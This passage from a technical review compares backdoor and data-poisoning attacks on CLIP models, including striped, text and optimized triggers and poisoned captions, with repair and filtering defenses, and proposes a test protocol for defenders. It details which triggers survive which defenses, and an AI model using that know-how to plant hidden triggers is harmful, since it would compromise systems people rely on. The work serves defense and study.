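In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein give a different account of how CleanCLIP works. They infer that it removes backdoors by moving the model's weights away from their poisoned state, and that the unimodal loss contributes little. When they tripled CleanCLIP's learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00003 on a version of OpenAI's CLIP backdoored with a striped patch as the trigger, attack success fell from 89.1% to 16.8%, and accuracy fell from 55.5% to 49.8%. Raising the weight of the unimodal loss, even to 1,000,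 hardly affected the backdoor.

This can't be true of every backdoor, because in Bansal and colleagues' tests the image-text loss alone hardly affected BadNet, while adding the unimodal loss removed most of it. The two findings are compatible if either an unfamiliar loss or a high learning rate can move the weights. A model pretrained with both losses would then need the high learning rate, which also damages what it has learned about clean images.

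However, changing the model's weights at random is not enough. Verma and colleagues tried shrinking all the weights and adding noise before fine-tuning, and separately tried heavy regularization, a penalty that constrains the weights. Neither gave a clean model with acceptable accuracy. Weighting the unimodal loss by 2, 4, 6 or 8 did not help either.

Longer fine-tuning roughly halved the drop in accuracy. With up to 100 epochs instead of 20, the relative drop on six million pairs went from 45% to 24%, which leaves an accuracy of about 18%. Verma and colleagues still count this as a failure.

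They also tried 200,000 clean pairs, and the loss rose to about 90%. The extra data is unlikely to be the reason, since the learning-rate search may have missed the best setting. It included no values between 0.0001 and 0.001, while the search with 100,000 pairs included several.

### A few poisoned pairs in the cleaning data

CleanCLIP assumes that the cleaning data contains no poison. Verma and colleagues relaxed this assumption by including 5 or 10 poisoned pairs among the 100,000 cleaning pairs. The resulting poisoning rates, 0.005% and 0.01%, are still one-tenth and one-fifth of the rate in the pretraining data.

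Five poisoned pairs were enough to undermine the repair. Models pretrained with the image-text loss kept their accuracy, but the backdoor still worked 30–50% of the time. Models pretrained with the combined loss on six million pairs lost about 80% of their accuracy when attack success was reduced to 5%. When the combined loss was used on three million pairs, no setting brought attack success below 90%.

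Over 20 epochs, the model processes those five pairs a total of 100 times. Judging by the poison rates in earlier experiments, that is far too few to create a new backdoor. But the model already has one, and even a few triggered images can keep its response to the trigger from fading.

The chance of such contamination depends on where the cleaning data comes from. If a dataset of three million pairs has 75 poisoned ones, a random sample of 100,000 pairs contains 2.5 poisoned pairs on average and has about an 11% chance of containing five or more. With 300 poisoned pairs, the average is 10. If the dataset has 400 million pairs and 300 are poisoned, the average is 0.075, and 93% of samples contain none. Random samples from very large datasets are therefore fairly safe if an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned pairs, but they are as risky as samples from small datasets if the attacker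 needs a fixed fraction.

PAR, the repair method in *Perturb and Recover*, may tolerate more contamination. It has no unimodal loss. It pushes the image and text vectors away from those of the poisoned model until the average squared distance reaches a threshold, while the image-text loss restores the match between images and captions. The default threshold of 2.15 corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.08, so the new vectors are roughly at right angles to the old ones.

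Singh and colleagues put 50 poisoned images into 250,000 cleaning pairs (0.02%), four times the share that undermined CleanCLIP. The trigger was a faint striped overlay. PAR reduced attack success from 95.6% to 10.7%, compared with 0.1% when the cleaning data was free of poison, and accuracy was 50.8% instead of 53.5%. PAR did much better than CleanCLIP, but Singh and colleagues had planted the backdoor with five epochs of fine-tuning on the image-text loss, so the result does not show that PAR would tolerate the same contamination in a model pretrained on poisoned data with unimodal losses.

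### Knowing when to stop

In an experiment, researchers can measure attack success after each epoch and keep the best model, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy.

For models pretrained with the image-text loss, this made little difference. In three repairs at different learning rates of the model trained on six million pairs, attack success fell smoothly and stayed low while accuracy stayed high, so a defender could fine-tune for as long as the budget allowed and use the final model.

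With the combined loss, the best model appeared partway through the repair. Further fine-tuning could lower accuracy and raise attack success again, so neither the last epoch nor the most accurate one was a safe choice. The table therefore understates the difficulty of repair for a real defender. For the combined model on six million pairs, Verma and colleagues chose the best of 460 candidates (23 learning rates over 20 epochs) knowing each one's attack success rate.

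An organization that controls pretraining could plant its own harmless backdoor, with a known trigger and label, and track its success rate during the repair. This would at least reveal a repair that is not working, but it would not prove that an attacker's backdoor was gone, because different triggers fade at different speeds.

GARD's search for harmful alterations might help detect poisoning in a downloaded model, because the alterations it finds tend to favor the attacker's label. When Wang and colleagues searched a model with a whole-image trigger, a faint change to the whole image raised the probability of the attacker's label by 30.6 percentage points more than a random change did, while a patch raised it by 0.03. In a model with a patch trigger, the optimized patch raised it by 3.4 points and the whole-image change by 0.1.

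A defender could repeat both searches after each epoch and keep fine-tuning while one label gains far more than the others. Nobody appears to have tested this as a stopping rule. It might fail late in a GARD repair, because GARD trains the model to resist these changes.

### Later repair methods

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison between the two pretraining losses or tested a newer repair on a model pretrained with unimodal losses. Wang and colleagues tested GARD on OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford and colleagues pretrained with the image-text loss alone. Singh and colleagues mostly used the same models, but they also applied PAR to a model trained from scratch on one million pairs with a Blended backdoor. Attack success fell from 91.3% to 0%, and accuracy rose from 5.9% to 6.1%. This suggests that PAR can remove a backdoor learned during pretraining, although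 the model was very weak.

GARD and PAR are both reasonable candidates for repairing models pretrained with unimodal losses. GARD searches for new alterations that the encoder handles badly, so its loss should start high even if the encoder has already learned to ignore ordinary color changes and tilts. PAR forces the vectors to move regardless of the pretraining loss. But the clustering loss was also new to the model and did not help, so only a test can show whether either method works.

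Comparisons with CleanCLIP also depend on how carefully researchers tune it. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) uses CleanCLIP's original settings, including the learning rate of 0.00001. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that BadCLIP still succeeded 92.1% of the time after CleanCLIP. Singh and colleagues reduced BadCLIP's success rate to 40.1% by tuning the learning rate and batch size. Accuracy was almost the same as in an earlier run that had left the success rate at 89.6%.

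### Choosing the two stages together

Suppose an organization plans to pretrain on six million pairs and to use CleanCLIP if it later suspects a backdoor. Verma and colleagues report that a model pretrained without unimodal losses has an accuracy of 23.8% before repair and 24.0% after it, while the matched checkpoint pretrained with them drops from 23.9% to 13.1%. In both models, the backdoor works more than 99% of the time before repair and at most 5% afterwards, so the image-text loss alone is the better choice.

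Matching the checkpoints hides the accuracy gain that unimodal losses are used for, so the choice is closer than the matched comparison makes it look. In the SLIP experiment on 15 million pairs, the relative gain was 14%. With the same gain here, the combined model would start at about 27.0% accuracy, and a repair that removed 45% of that would leave 14.8%. The combined model would then have the higher expected accuracy only if the chance of needing a repair were below about 26%. With the longer repair, which removed 24% of the accuracy, the limit would be about 49%.

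These limits are rough because they assume the gain carries over and a more accurate model loses the same share of its accuracy during repair. They also favor the combined model by assuming the defender can find the best epoch. The gain is uncertain at this scale, since the combined loss lowered accuracy in Bansal and colleagues' BadNet test.

Verma and colleagues recommend pretraining with the image-text loss alone. This is sensible for anyone who expects to rely on CleanCLIP, especially anyone who plans to repair every model as a precaution. An organization that wants the accuracy gain from unimodal losses should first pretrain a small model with a planted backdoor and check that its intended repair can remove the backdoor.

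## Testing with poisons that augmentation does not disturb

The outcome of such a check depends on which backdoor the organization plants. Most tests of augmentation-based defenses use triggers made of random noise, either as a patch (BadNet) or as an overlay on the whole image (Blended). In *Perturb and Recover* (CVPR Findings 2026), Singh and colleagues replaced the noise with simple patterns. After repair with CleanCLIP, a noise patch still worked on 14.5% of test images, but a striped patch of the same size worked on 62.3%.

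### What an augmentation teaches the model

If CleanCLIP's augmentation shifts an image's colors, the unimodal loss trains the encoder to give the image nearly the same vector whatever its colors. A trigger that works by shifting colors then loses its effect, even though the clean data never contained that trigger. The loss does not train the encoder to ignore changes that the augmentation never makes.

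A linear model makes this more precise. Suppose a small change d to an image moves its vector by about Jd, where the matrix J describes the encoder's sensitivity. Training on altered copies makes Ja small for every change a that the augmentation produces. Any trigger t can be split into a combination of such changes and a remainder r. After training, the trigger moves the vector by only about Jr, so it survives to the extent that the augmentation cannot reproduce it. Real encoders are not linear, and fine-tuning also weakens some responses incidentally, so the model describes only a tendency.

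Singh and colleagues explain the good results on noise in this way, suggesting that the augmentations probably include random noise. That suggestion is doubtful because AutoAugment's standard operations do not add noise, although a few, such as sharpening and reducing the number of color levels, alter fine detail. A test in which the researchers changed the augmentations is better evidence.

### Stripes, triangles and text

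Singh and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP, with a ResNet-50 image encoder, for five epochs on about 400,000 pairs, 2,000 (0.5%) of them poisoned. They then repaired each model with CleanCLIP or with PAR, their own method, on 250,000 clean pairs. The table shows zero-shot attack success rates on ImageNet.

| Trigger | Before repair | RoCLIP, adapted | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 75.1% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
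| Striped patch | 99.8% | 82.0% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Noise overlay | 99.4% | 1.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Striped overlay | 95.6% | 7.0% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Triangle overlay | 85.7% | 37.1% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| Text overlay | 95.6% | 59.1% | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| WaNet | 99.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Clean accuracy was about 57% before the repair, 53% after CleanCLIP or PAR, and 47–48% after RoCLIP.

CleanCLIP did much worse against every pattern than against noise. Increasing the weight on its unimodal loss did not help against the striped patch. Adding stripes to the augmentations cut the striped overlay's success rate from 61.8% to 0.1%, but cut the text overlay's only from 42.4% to 34.6%. This is consistent with an augmentation protecting mainly against triggers that resemble it. A defender cannot add every possible pattern, so an attacker can use one that was left out.

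The RoCLIP results are weak evidence of how RoCLIP performs in its intended use, pretraining from scratch. Singh and colleagues instead used it to fine-tune a pretrained CLIP model on the poisoned data. RoCLIP's results also fit the noise explanation less well, since the noise patch survived almost as often as the striped one. They also tried to adapt SafeCLIP, but against the striped overlay, attack success was still 41% and accuracy was only 39%. They did not test either method against the new patterns in full pretraining.

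### Moving the encoders instead of altering the images

PAR tries to avoid depending on the trigger by pushing the encoders away from the poisoned model's outputs. Let $I_j^P$ and $T_j^P$ be the vectors that a frozen copy of the poisoned model gives to the j-th image and caption. The average squared distance of the new image vectors from the old ones is

$$S_I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert I_j-I_j^P\rVert^2 = 2-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\langle I_j,I_j^P\rangle$$

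$S_T$ is the same quantity for captions. With a threshold θ, PAR minimizes

$$L_{\text{PAR}} = L-\frac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbb{1}[S_I\le\theta]\,S_I+\mathbb{1}[S_T\le\theta]\,S_T\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the image-text loss on clean pairs, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. While a distance is below θ, the minus sign means that minimizing the loss increases that distance. Above θ that term is zero, and the image-text loss rebuilds the match between images and captions. The clean pairs contain no trigger, so training on them does not train the model to rebuild the backdoor. If the distance falls back below θ, the term applies again.

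The formula does not guarantee that the backdoor disappears. If training rotated all image and text vectors in the same way, they could end up far from their old positions while every similarity between an image and a caption stayed the same, so the triggered images would still match the attacker's label. Training is unlikely to produce exactly this rotation, but a partial version might help explain why the striped patch still works 42.4% of the time.

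PAR also depends on augmentation more than its description suggests. It adds random noise to some images and blanks out a small area in others. Against the striped overlay, attack success after PAR was 18.7% with blanking alone and 0.1% with both. The noise is much stronger than the faint stripes, so the model may simply have learned to ignore disturbances of that size. The striped patch and the text overlay have far more contrast, and PAR removed them least well of all the patterns. With a learning-rate schedule like CleanCLIP's, attack success for the striped overlay was 25.4% after PAR, although accuracy was slightly higher.

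Repairing a model as a precaution can reduce its accuracy. When Singh and colleagues applied PAR to a clean CLIP model, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 59.6% to 54.3%.

The clean pairs can use images from a text-to-image model. On a model with a vision transformer, PAR reduced the striped patch's attack success rate to 50.1% with 250,000 real pairs, 15.9% with 250,000 generated pairs, and 3.7% with 500,000 generated pairs. Accuracy was 54.4%, 50.0% and 48.0%, respectively, so part of the better removal may come from changing the model more. Generated pairs are still attractive for a defender who has no verified data.

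### Triggers optimized on a model

An attacker with access to a similar model can use it to optimize a trigger rather than just choose an unusual pattern. *BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) optimizes a patch so that the model already associates triggered images with the target label before poisoning. Poisoning then presumably has to change the model less, which would leave less for clean fine-tuning to undo.

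CleanCLIP's results against BadCLIP again depend on who runs the test. With a ResNet-50 encoder, the attack's success rate after the repair was 89.6% in the tests of *BadCLIP++* and 20.0% in the GARD experiments. These results differ too much for either one to count as CleanCLIP's score against BadCLIP, though even 20% is far too high for a usable model.

BadCLIP++ is a 2026 successor by some of the same researchers. It uses a small patch that looks like a QR code and keeps the original wording in its false captions, which makes the pairs harder to filter out. The table gives the paper's attack success rates with 1,500 of 500,000 pairs (0.3%) poisoned.

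| Defense | BadNet | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ | Clean accuracy with BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 98.8% | 99.99% | 58.9% |
| CleanCLIP | 17.1% | 89.6% | 99.98% | 54.5% |
| CleanerCLIP | 38.8% | 1.6% | 96.3% | 53.2% |
| RoCLIP | 91.1% | 90.1% | 97.1% | 57.0% |
| SafeCLIP | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 15.2% |

The paper's abstract reports attack success above 99.90% under nineteen defenses, but the paper's own results for CleanerCLIP, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP contradict this. The model's 57% accuracy with RoCLIP also means it was already pretrained, so this is again not a test of RoCLIP in pretraining.

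Testing a defense against only one strong attack can make it look more effective than it is. CleanerCLIP almost eliminated BadCLIP, but the much simpler BadNet still had a success rate of 38.8%, and BadCLIP++ had one of 96.3%.

Much of BadCLIP++'s persistence requires control over training. The full attack adds two terms to the training loss that keep the backdoor stable during later fine-tuning. Someone who publishes a poisoned model could add these terms, but someone who only plants image-text pairs on the web could not. Without the terms, the attack succeeded 81.1% of the time after CleanCLIP. This is the more relevant figure for poisoned web data, and it still shows a serious failure of the defense.

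The less conspicuous captions also weaken the attack on their own. When the researchers gave BadCLIP the new captions and changed nothing else, its success rate fell from 98.8% to 63.2% without a defense and from 89.6% to 24.0% after CleanCLIP. The better-optimized trigger and a more careful choice of images made up for the drop. A filter that forces attackers to write plausible captions may therefore weaken simple attacks even when it catches few poisoned pairs.

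### Poisoned captions

*ToxicTextCLIP* (NeurIPS 2025) describes attacks that use no trigger in the images. For targeted poisoning, the attacker pairs an ordinary photo with fluent captions about a different class. The attacker chooses captions whose background details also suit that class, and uses a language model to generate more of them. Cropping or recoloring the photo removes nothing the attack needs, and swapping a few words in the caption usually leaves its subject unchanged.

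The table shows how many of the 24 target photos the model misclassified as the attacker intended. The rows for ordinary captions show results for an earlier attack that does not tailor its text.

| Captions and dataset | No defense | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored, Conceptual Captions | 23 (96%) | 17 (71%) | about 15 (64%) | 18 (75%) |
| Ordinary, Conceptual Captions | 15 (63%) | 8 (33%) | 6 (25%) | 11 (46%) |
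| Tailored, YFCC | 22 (92%) | 18 (75%) | 13 (54%) | 20 (83%) |
| Ordinary, YFCC | 16 (67%) | 12 (50%) | 4 (17%) | 14 (58%) |

These results fill a gap left by Bansal and colleagues, who did not test CleanCLIP on targeted poisoning. Fine-tuning on other dog photos evidently does little to correct the model's error on one particular dog photo. Over both datasets, CleanCLIP reduced the number of successful attacks from 31 to 25 of 48 with ordinary captions, a drop that could be chance, and from 45 to 38 with tailored captions.

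Like SafeCLIP, RoCLIP trained for only ten epochs here, and it may have replaced captions too late. By default it first replaces them in the third epoch, but without a defense the attack had already succeeded on half of its targets by the second epoch.

The paper also tests backdoors with the trigger in the text. The attacker adds a rare word or a fixed sentence to captions about other things and pairs those captions with photos of boats. After training, any search query that contains the trigger should return a boat. The table gives the share of triggered queries that returned an image of the target class first. Without an attack, this share is 0.4%.

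| Trigger and dataset | No defense | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word, Conceptual Captions | 92.7% | 48.2% | 29.7% | 90.7% |
| Sentence, Conceptual Captions | 98.7% | 91.2% | 61.0% | 86.6% |
| Word, YFCC | 70.6% | 25.9% | 23.5% | 58.2% |
| Sentence, YFCC | 79.1% | 72.7% | 41.5% | 56.5% |

RoCLIP weakened the single-word trigger far more than the sentence trigger on both datasets, probably because its text augmentation sometimes deletes or replaces a single word but usually leaves enough of a sentence intact. The sentence attack also used 50 images instead of 20, which could explain part of the difference. CleanCLIP alters clean captions without the trigger and inserts only synonyms of words already there, so it does little to train the text encoder to ignore an unrelated word.

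*ToxicTextCLIP* suggests using language models to find captions that read oddly, or checking whether the image shows what the caption mentions. The second idea seems better because a filter that rejects unusual text would discard clean captions first. The paper found that its generated captions were more predictable to a language model than the original web captions, with a perplexity of 409 compared with 755.

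### Searching for the changes a model is sensitive to

GARD, which Wang and colleagues released in November 2026, replaces the fixed list of augmentations with a search for the most disruptive faint change and patch. It brought attack success below 1% in all 12 combinations of six attacks and two image encoders.

Three of the 12 results are weak evidence, because ordinary fine-tuning with the image-text loss also reduced attack success to less than 1%. The other nine include BadCLIP, which still succeeded about 90% of the time on both encoders after that fine-tuning. The comparison with PAR is less fair, because Wang and colleagues started PAR at a tenth of the learning rate its designers used. This probably explains much of why a BadNet patch still succeeded 41% of the time on the vision transformer after PAR.

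A comparison with standard adversarial training shows that even searching for harmful changes protects mainly against the kinds of change included in the search. Adversarial training also looks for the most harmful faint change to each image, but it doesn't try patches. With a ResNet-50 encoder, it reduced the attack success rate of two whole-image triggers to 0.2% or less, but left BadNet's patch at 54% and BadCLIP's at 77%.

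GARD's two searches work against a wider range of triggers, and they need not match the trigger closely. A search patch of 24 pixels or more cut the attack success rate of BadCLIP's 16-pixel patch to below 1%, while a 16-pixel search patch left it at 6.6%. The faint change was also enough against Blended, whose overlay is much stronger.

Wang and colleagues did not test GARD on WaNet's warping, on striped, triangular or text overlays, on a striped patch, or on BadCLIP++. They also left out label-consistent backdoors, targeted poisoning and poisoned captions. GARD alters only images, so there is little reason to expect it to remove a trigger in the text. The outcome is harder to predict for the patterns of Singh and colleagues, and the test would be easy to run.

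GARD is also very sensitive to poison in its cleaning data. One triggered image with the attacker's label among the 20,000 clean ones raised BadCLIP's success rate from 0.8% to 19.0%, and two raised it to 68.7%. Accuracy hardly changed, so a defender would get no warning. However, a defender can inspect 20,000 images by hand, and a false pair is unlikely if they write the captions from checked labels.

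### A test protocol

To check whether a defense works on their own model, a defender can plant several harmless backdoors and try to remove them. The following tests are based on published failures.

1. **Several families of triggers.** *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) lists patches, blended textures, geometric shapes, stickers and typographic cues. Warping, a label-consistent attack and one optimized trigger should be added. The defender should tune the defense on some families and keep the others for the final test, since tuning on all of them would hide the weakness that the stripes exposed.

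2. **Poisoned text.** This means targeted poisoning with captions that suit the false class, and a backdoor with a word or sentence as its trigger. A defense that alters only images may fail both.

3. **At least two image encoders.** After CleanCLIP, the triangle overlay worked 48.7% of the time with a ResNet-50 and 91.4% with a vision transformer. For the striped overlay the order was reversed, at 61.8% and 15.2%. Neither encoder is a safe stand-in for the other.

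4. **Retrieval as well as classification.** With the vision transformer, PAR reduced the triangle overlay to 15.9% in zero-shot classification. But for 91.5% of triggered images, the attacker's label still appeared among the five captions the model ranked highest. Someone who uses CLIP for search would hardly have benefited from the repair. Ordinary retrieval also belongs beside clean accuracy: in GARD's retrieval test, it fell from 81.1% to 73.5% for one of the six backdoored models.

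5. **Enough targets, labels and runs.** For targeted poisoning, 59 independent targets without a success are needed to put the true rate below 5% with 95% confidence. For backdoors, the number of test images is rarely the problem, but the choice of label can be. After CleanCLIP, the striped patch worked 37.7% of the time when the label was "refrigerator" and 72.9% when it was "strawberry". Three runs of PAR on the striped patch had a standard deviation of about six points.

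6. **Ordinary fine-tuning for comparison.** If fine-tuning on the same clean pairs with the image-text loss already removes a backdoor, that backdoor cannot show what the defense adds. Both methods should get the same data and an equally careful search for a learning rate.

7. **An attacker who knows the defense.** Wang and colleagues tried this in two ways. One attacker simulated GARD's repair during the attack and trained the backdoor to survive it, and the other trained the model to react less to the changes GARD searches for. Both failed, but they built on BadCLIP's patch and on a faint whole-image trigger, the two shapes that GARD looks for. Singh and colleagues poisoned a PAR-repaired model a second time, and PAR removed the backdoor again, but the attacker had not adapted the trigger to PAR. A harder test would look for a trigger that the defense's alterations cannot imitate, as the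 stripes did for CleanCLIP.

Seven triggers, two encoders and three labels make 42 poisoned models, which can be repaired with modest compute. On a single consumer graphics card, Wang and colleagues needed 42.5 minutes for a GARD repair and 215 minutes for CleanCLIP with 500,000 pairs. At those speeds, 42 repairs would take about 30 hours with GARD and a little over six days with CleanCLIP, not counting the time to plant the backdoors. Testing a pretraining defense takes far more compute because every poisoned model needs its own pretraining run.

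## Whether the defenses hold at web scale

No published test shows whether augmentation-based defenses can protect a pretraining run on hundreds of millions of pairs. The largest run in which one of them stopped a planted attack used three million pairs, which is 0.75% of the 400 million used to train OpenAI's CLIP and 0.06% of a five-billion-pair dataset. The computation needed for larger runs looks manageable. The defenses' schedules are a harder problem because they are designed for a model that sees the same pairs dozens of times.

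### The largest tests

The table separates models that learned the poison during pretraining from large models that researchers poisoned afterwards. "Outlier filtering" removes suspicious pairs before training.

| Defense | Largest poisoned pretraining run | Larger or later test |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented inputs alone | 100,000 pairs | None |
| OTCCLIP | 1 million | None |
| Outlier filtering | 2.3 million | Detection only, on a 12-million-pair dataset |
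| RoCLIP | 3 million | Fine-tuning of OpenAI's CLIP on poisoned data |
| SafeCLIP | 3 million | First ranking only, on a 12-million-pair dataset |
| Unimodal losses | 6 million (attack succeeded) | Further training of OpenAI's CLIP on 6 million pairs |
| CleanCLIP | 6 million | Repair of OpenAI's CLIP, poisoned afterwards |
| PAR | 1 million | Repair of OpenAI's CLIP, poisoned afterwards |
| CleanerCLIP and GARD | None | Repair of OpenAI's CLIP, poisoned afterwards |

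No defense appears to have succeeded in a pretraining run above three million pairs. Verma and colleagues used unimodal losses in a six-million-pair run to raise accuracy, but these losses did not stop the backdoor.

The compute required probably explains the gap. Huang and colleagues needed about 100 GPU-hours to pretrain one model on 2.3 million pairs for 30 epochs. At that rate, pretraining one model on 400 million pairs would take about 17,000 GPU-hours, and comparing several attacks and defenses requires dozens of models.

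### Repairing the 400-million-pair CLIP

Bansal and colleagues tested CleanCLIP on OpenAI's CLIP. They first planted a BadNet backdoor by fine-tuning the model for five epochs on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 (0.3%) were poisoned. The backdoor worked 94.6% of the time, and the model's ImageNet accuracy was 58.4%. Fine-tuning with CleanCLIP on 250,000 clean pairs cut the backdoor's success rate to 17% and lowered accuracy slightly, to 57%.

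This is good evidence that the repair can preserve most of a strong model's accuracy, which tests on models with 19% accuracy could not show. It is much weaker evidence about removing poison from the original pretraining data, a limitation shared by other repairs tested on models poisoned by fine-tuning. The same 1,500 pairs would make up 0.0004% of the pretraining data, and the model would train on them throughout pretraining rather than only in a short final stage. It is unknown whether that would make the backdoor easier or harder to remove.

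A public model may offer a more realistic test. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake in Conceptual Captions, all with the same caption, and suspected that they act as an accidental backdoor. They reconstructed a trigger from OpenCLIP's public model trained on Conceptual 12M, a related dataset. When they pasted the trigger onto ImageNet photos, the model chose the cake caption 98.9% of the time. The same search for a great white shark caption, on their own model, gave triggers that worked only 45% and 13% of the time, so the search alone is unlikely to explain the cake result. Repairing the OpenCLIP model would test CleanCLIP or GARD on a backdoor learned during pretraining on about 12 million pairs, but nobody appears to have tried.

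### How much poison SafeCLIP lets through

Yang and colleagues measured how much poison entered SafeCLIP's first safe set at three dataset sizes, with 0.05% of the pairs poisoned. They report a poison rate "per attack" but don't make clear whether it is a share of all the data or of the safe set. The last two columns give the number of surviving poisoned pairs under each reading, and the last row applies the rates for three million pairs to 400 million pairs.

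| Training pairs | Poisoned pairs before the split | First safe set | Reported poison rate | Survivors, if a share of all data | Survivors, if a share of the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | 6.25% | 0.00176% | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 500 | 11.38% | 0.000375% | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 million | 1,500 | 17.79% | 0.000606% | 18 | 3.2 |
| 400 million (extrapolated) | 200,000 | 17.79% | 0.000606% | 2,400 | 430 |

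The figures can be fractional because they are averages over several attacks. The second reading is more likely because, in a separate ablation, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs entered the safe set, and 0.43 out of 500 is also about 0.09%.

With SafeCLIP, the poison rate fell sharply between 100,000 and one million pairs, then rose again at three million. Under the second reading, the share of poisoned pairs that survived rose from 0.09% to 0.22%. Yang and colleagues conclude from the earlier fall that SafeCLIP can protect pretraining on large datasets, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

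Even at three million pairs, the surviving poisoned pairs could matter, because three can be enough for targeted poisoning to succeed 40% of the time. But SafeCLIP stopped all 16 targeted attacks at this size, so the augmentation and later rankings probably help. At 400 million pairs, 2,400 surviving poisoned pairs would exceed the 1,000 per target that worked on LAION-400M, while 430 would not. If the number needed for a backdoor stays fixed at 75 to 300 as the dataset grows, either count would be enough.

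These extrapolations assume that the attacker poisons 0.05% of the dataset for each target. In a dataset of 400 million pairs, that is 200,000 poisoned pairs for one photo and 3.2 million for 16. If the 0.05% and the survivors are instead totals across all 16 targets, the extrapolated numbers of survivors per target fall to about 150 and 27.

A more plausible attacker has 1,000 poisoned pairs for one target. If the first split lets through the same shares as it does in a dataset of three million pairs, 12 of them would get through under the first reading and two under the second. For 300 backdoor pairs, the numbers would be about four and one. The first split would therefore stop most of a realistic attack, if it ranks pairs as well in a much larger dataset.

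Some evidence suggests that SafeCLIP may not hold at web scale. Huang and colleagues ran its warm-up and ranking on Conceptual Captions and Conceptual 12M. The table gives the chance that a random poisoned pair looks more suspicious than a random clean one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Trigger | Conceptual Captions (2.3 million pairs) | Conceptual 12M |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 83% | 89% |
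| WaNet | 86% | 88% |
| SIG (faint periodic signal) | 82% | 58% |
| Blended | 57% | 30% |
| Photo filter | 46% | 26% |
| Label-consistent | 47% | 41% |

On the larger dataset, three kinds of poisoned pair looked better matched than most clean pairs. A random Blended pair outranked a random clean one 70% of the time, so many of these pairs would probably enter the safe set as it grows. The result does not show how many poisoned pairs would enter the first safe set, which takes only the top of the ranking. The test also used a poison rate of 0.1% for most triggers, or about 12,000 pairs, and a smaller attack would reinforce itself less. Still, it is the only test of any part of SafeCLIP on more than three million pairs, and the ranking got worse for four of the six triggers.

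### Schedules made for many passes

OpenAI trained CLIP for 32 passes over its 400 million pairs, or 12.8 billion examples in total. The same number of examples would cover a dataset of five billion pairs only about 2.6 times. The defenses' training schedules would fit CLIP's run badly and would hardly fit a run on the larger dataset at all.

By default, RoCLIP does its first match in the third epoch. In the five-billion-pair run, that would be after 78% of the training, when the model would already have seen every poisoned pair twice with its false caption.

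SafeCLIP has a larger problem because its five unimodal warm-up epochs would take longer than the entire five-billion-pair run. After the warm-up, the safe set grows by 1% of the data per epoch. If it starts at 18%, it reaches 28% after ten epochs, and the image-text loss has still not been applied to the other 72% of pairs. Over those ten epochs, the model gets about as much image-text training as in 2.2 ordinary passes over the data. Accuracy would almost certainly suffer, although the unimodal losses would make up for part of the missing training.

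Fewer passes over the data also give an attacker fewer chances, but this is not enough protection. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, half of the targeted attacks had succeeded by the time the model had seen each falsely captioned photo at most 70 times. The model trained on one million pairs, in much smaller batches than a web-scale run would use.

Both schedules could count updates instead of epochs. In Yang and colleagues' test of RoCLIP on one million pairs, the two ordinary epochs before the first match took about 3,900 updates, and the matching epoch about 1,950. A larger run could alternate blocks of these lengths. With batches of 32,768, the first block would cover 128 million examples, or about a third of one pass over 400 million pairs. The encoders would see 64 times as many examples before the first match as in the original test, so they should match captions better. Most poisoned pairs would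 not yet have appeared. After the first block, a poisoned image would still get its own false caption about two times in three, as it does when the schedule counts epochs.

SafeCLIP's warm-up may need a certain number of examples rather than five full passes over the data. On MSCOCO, five epochs were enough, and they amount to only 400,000 examples. The safe set could grow over 48 equal steps of the run, in place of the original 48 epochs. In a run of 12.8 billion examples, each step would last about 8,100 batches, or 267 million examples.

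The repeated ranking, which takes a tenth as long as an epoch, would then take longer. At 400 million pairs, it would add about 15% to the time for each step, and at five billion it would take nearly twice as long as the step. Reusing the similarities that training already computes, and judging each pair when its batch arrives, would take less time. But a pair may appear only two or three times, so SafeCLIP would have little chance to correct a mistake.

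Nobody appears to have tested any of these changes. Small experiments could do so by training on three million pairs for two or three passes and comparing epoch-based schedules with update-based ones.

### What a caption pool would cost

RoCLIP's pool is 2% of the dataset's size, so a dataset of 400 million pairs needs a pool of eight million caption vectors. At 1,024 two-byte numbers per vector, the pool takes up about 16 GB, which is manageable when many GPUs share it. Training with batches of 32,768 would replace the whole pool every 244 batches. For five billion pairs, the pool would take up about 205 GB.

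Searching the pool is a greater burden than storing it. Comparing one image with eight million captions takes about 8.2 billion multiplications, more than a ResNet-50 image encoder needs to process the image. The added computation would be noticeable with such a small encoder, but minor with the much larger ones that web-scale runs can use. The search is also needed only in matching epochs, and approximate search could reduce the computation.

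The pool could also be smaller, since its size affected accuracy but not security in the tests on 100,000 pairs. A pool of one million captions would take 2 GB and reduce the search time to an eighth.

A large pool might partly solve RoCLIP's accuracy problem. If 50 in every million captions mention a rare animal, a pool of 20,000 captions contains one such caption on average, and a pool of eight million contains 400. But in existing results, RoCLIP gained far less accuracy than plain CLIP when the dataset and the pool tripled in size.

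For OTCCLIP, Zhang and colleagues use a pool of 10,000 captions whatever the dataset size, so the computation per image would not grow with the dataset. Expanding the pool to eight million captions would be impractical, because OTCCLIP keeps a vector for every word and solves a transport problem for every caption. For RoCLIP, compute and memory are not the main obstacle to a large pool.

### Cleaning the data before training

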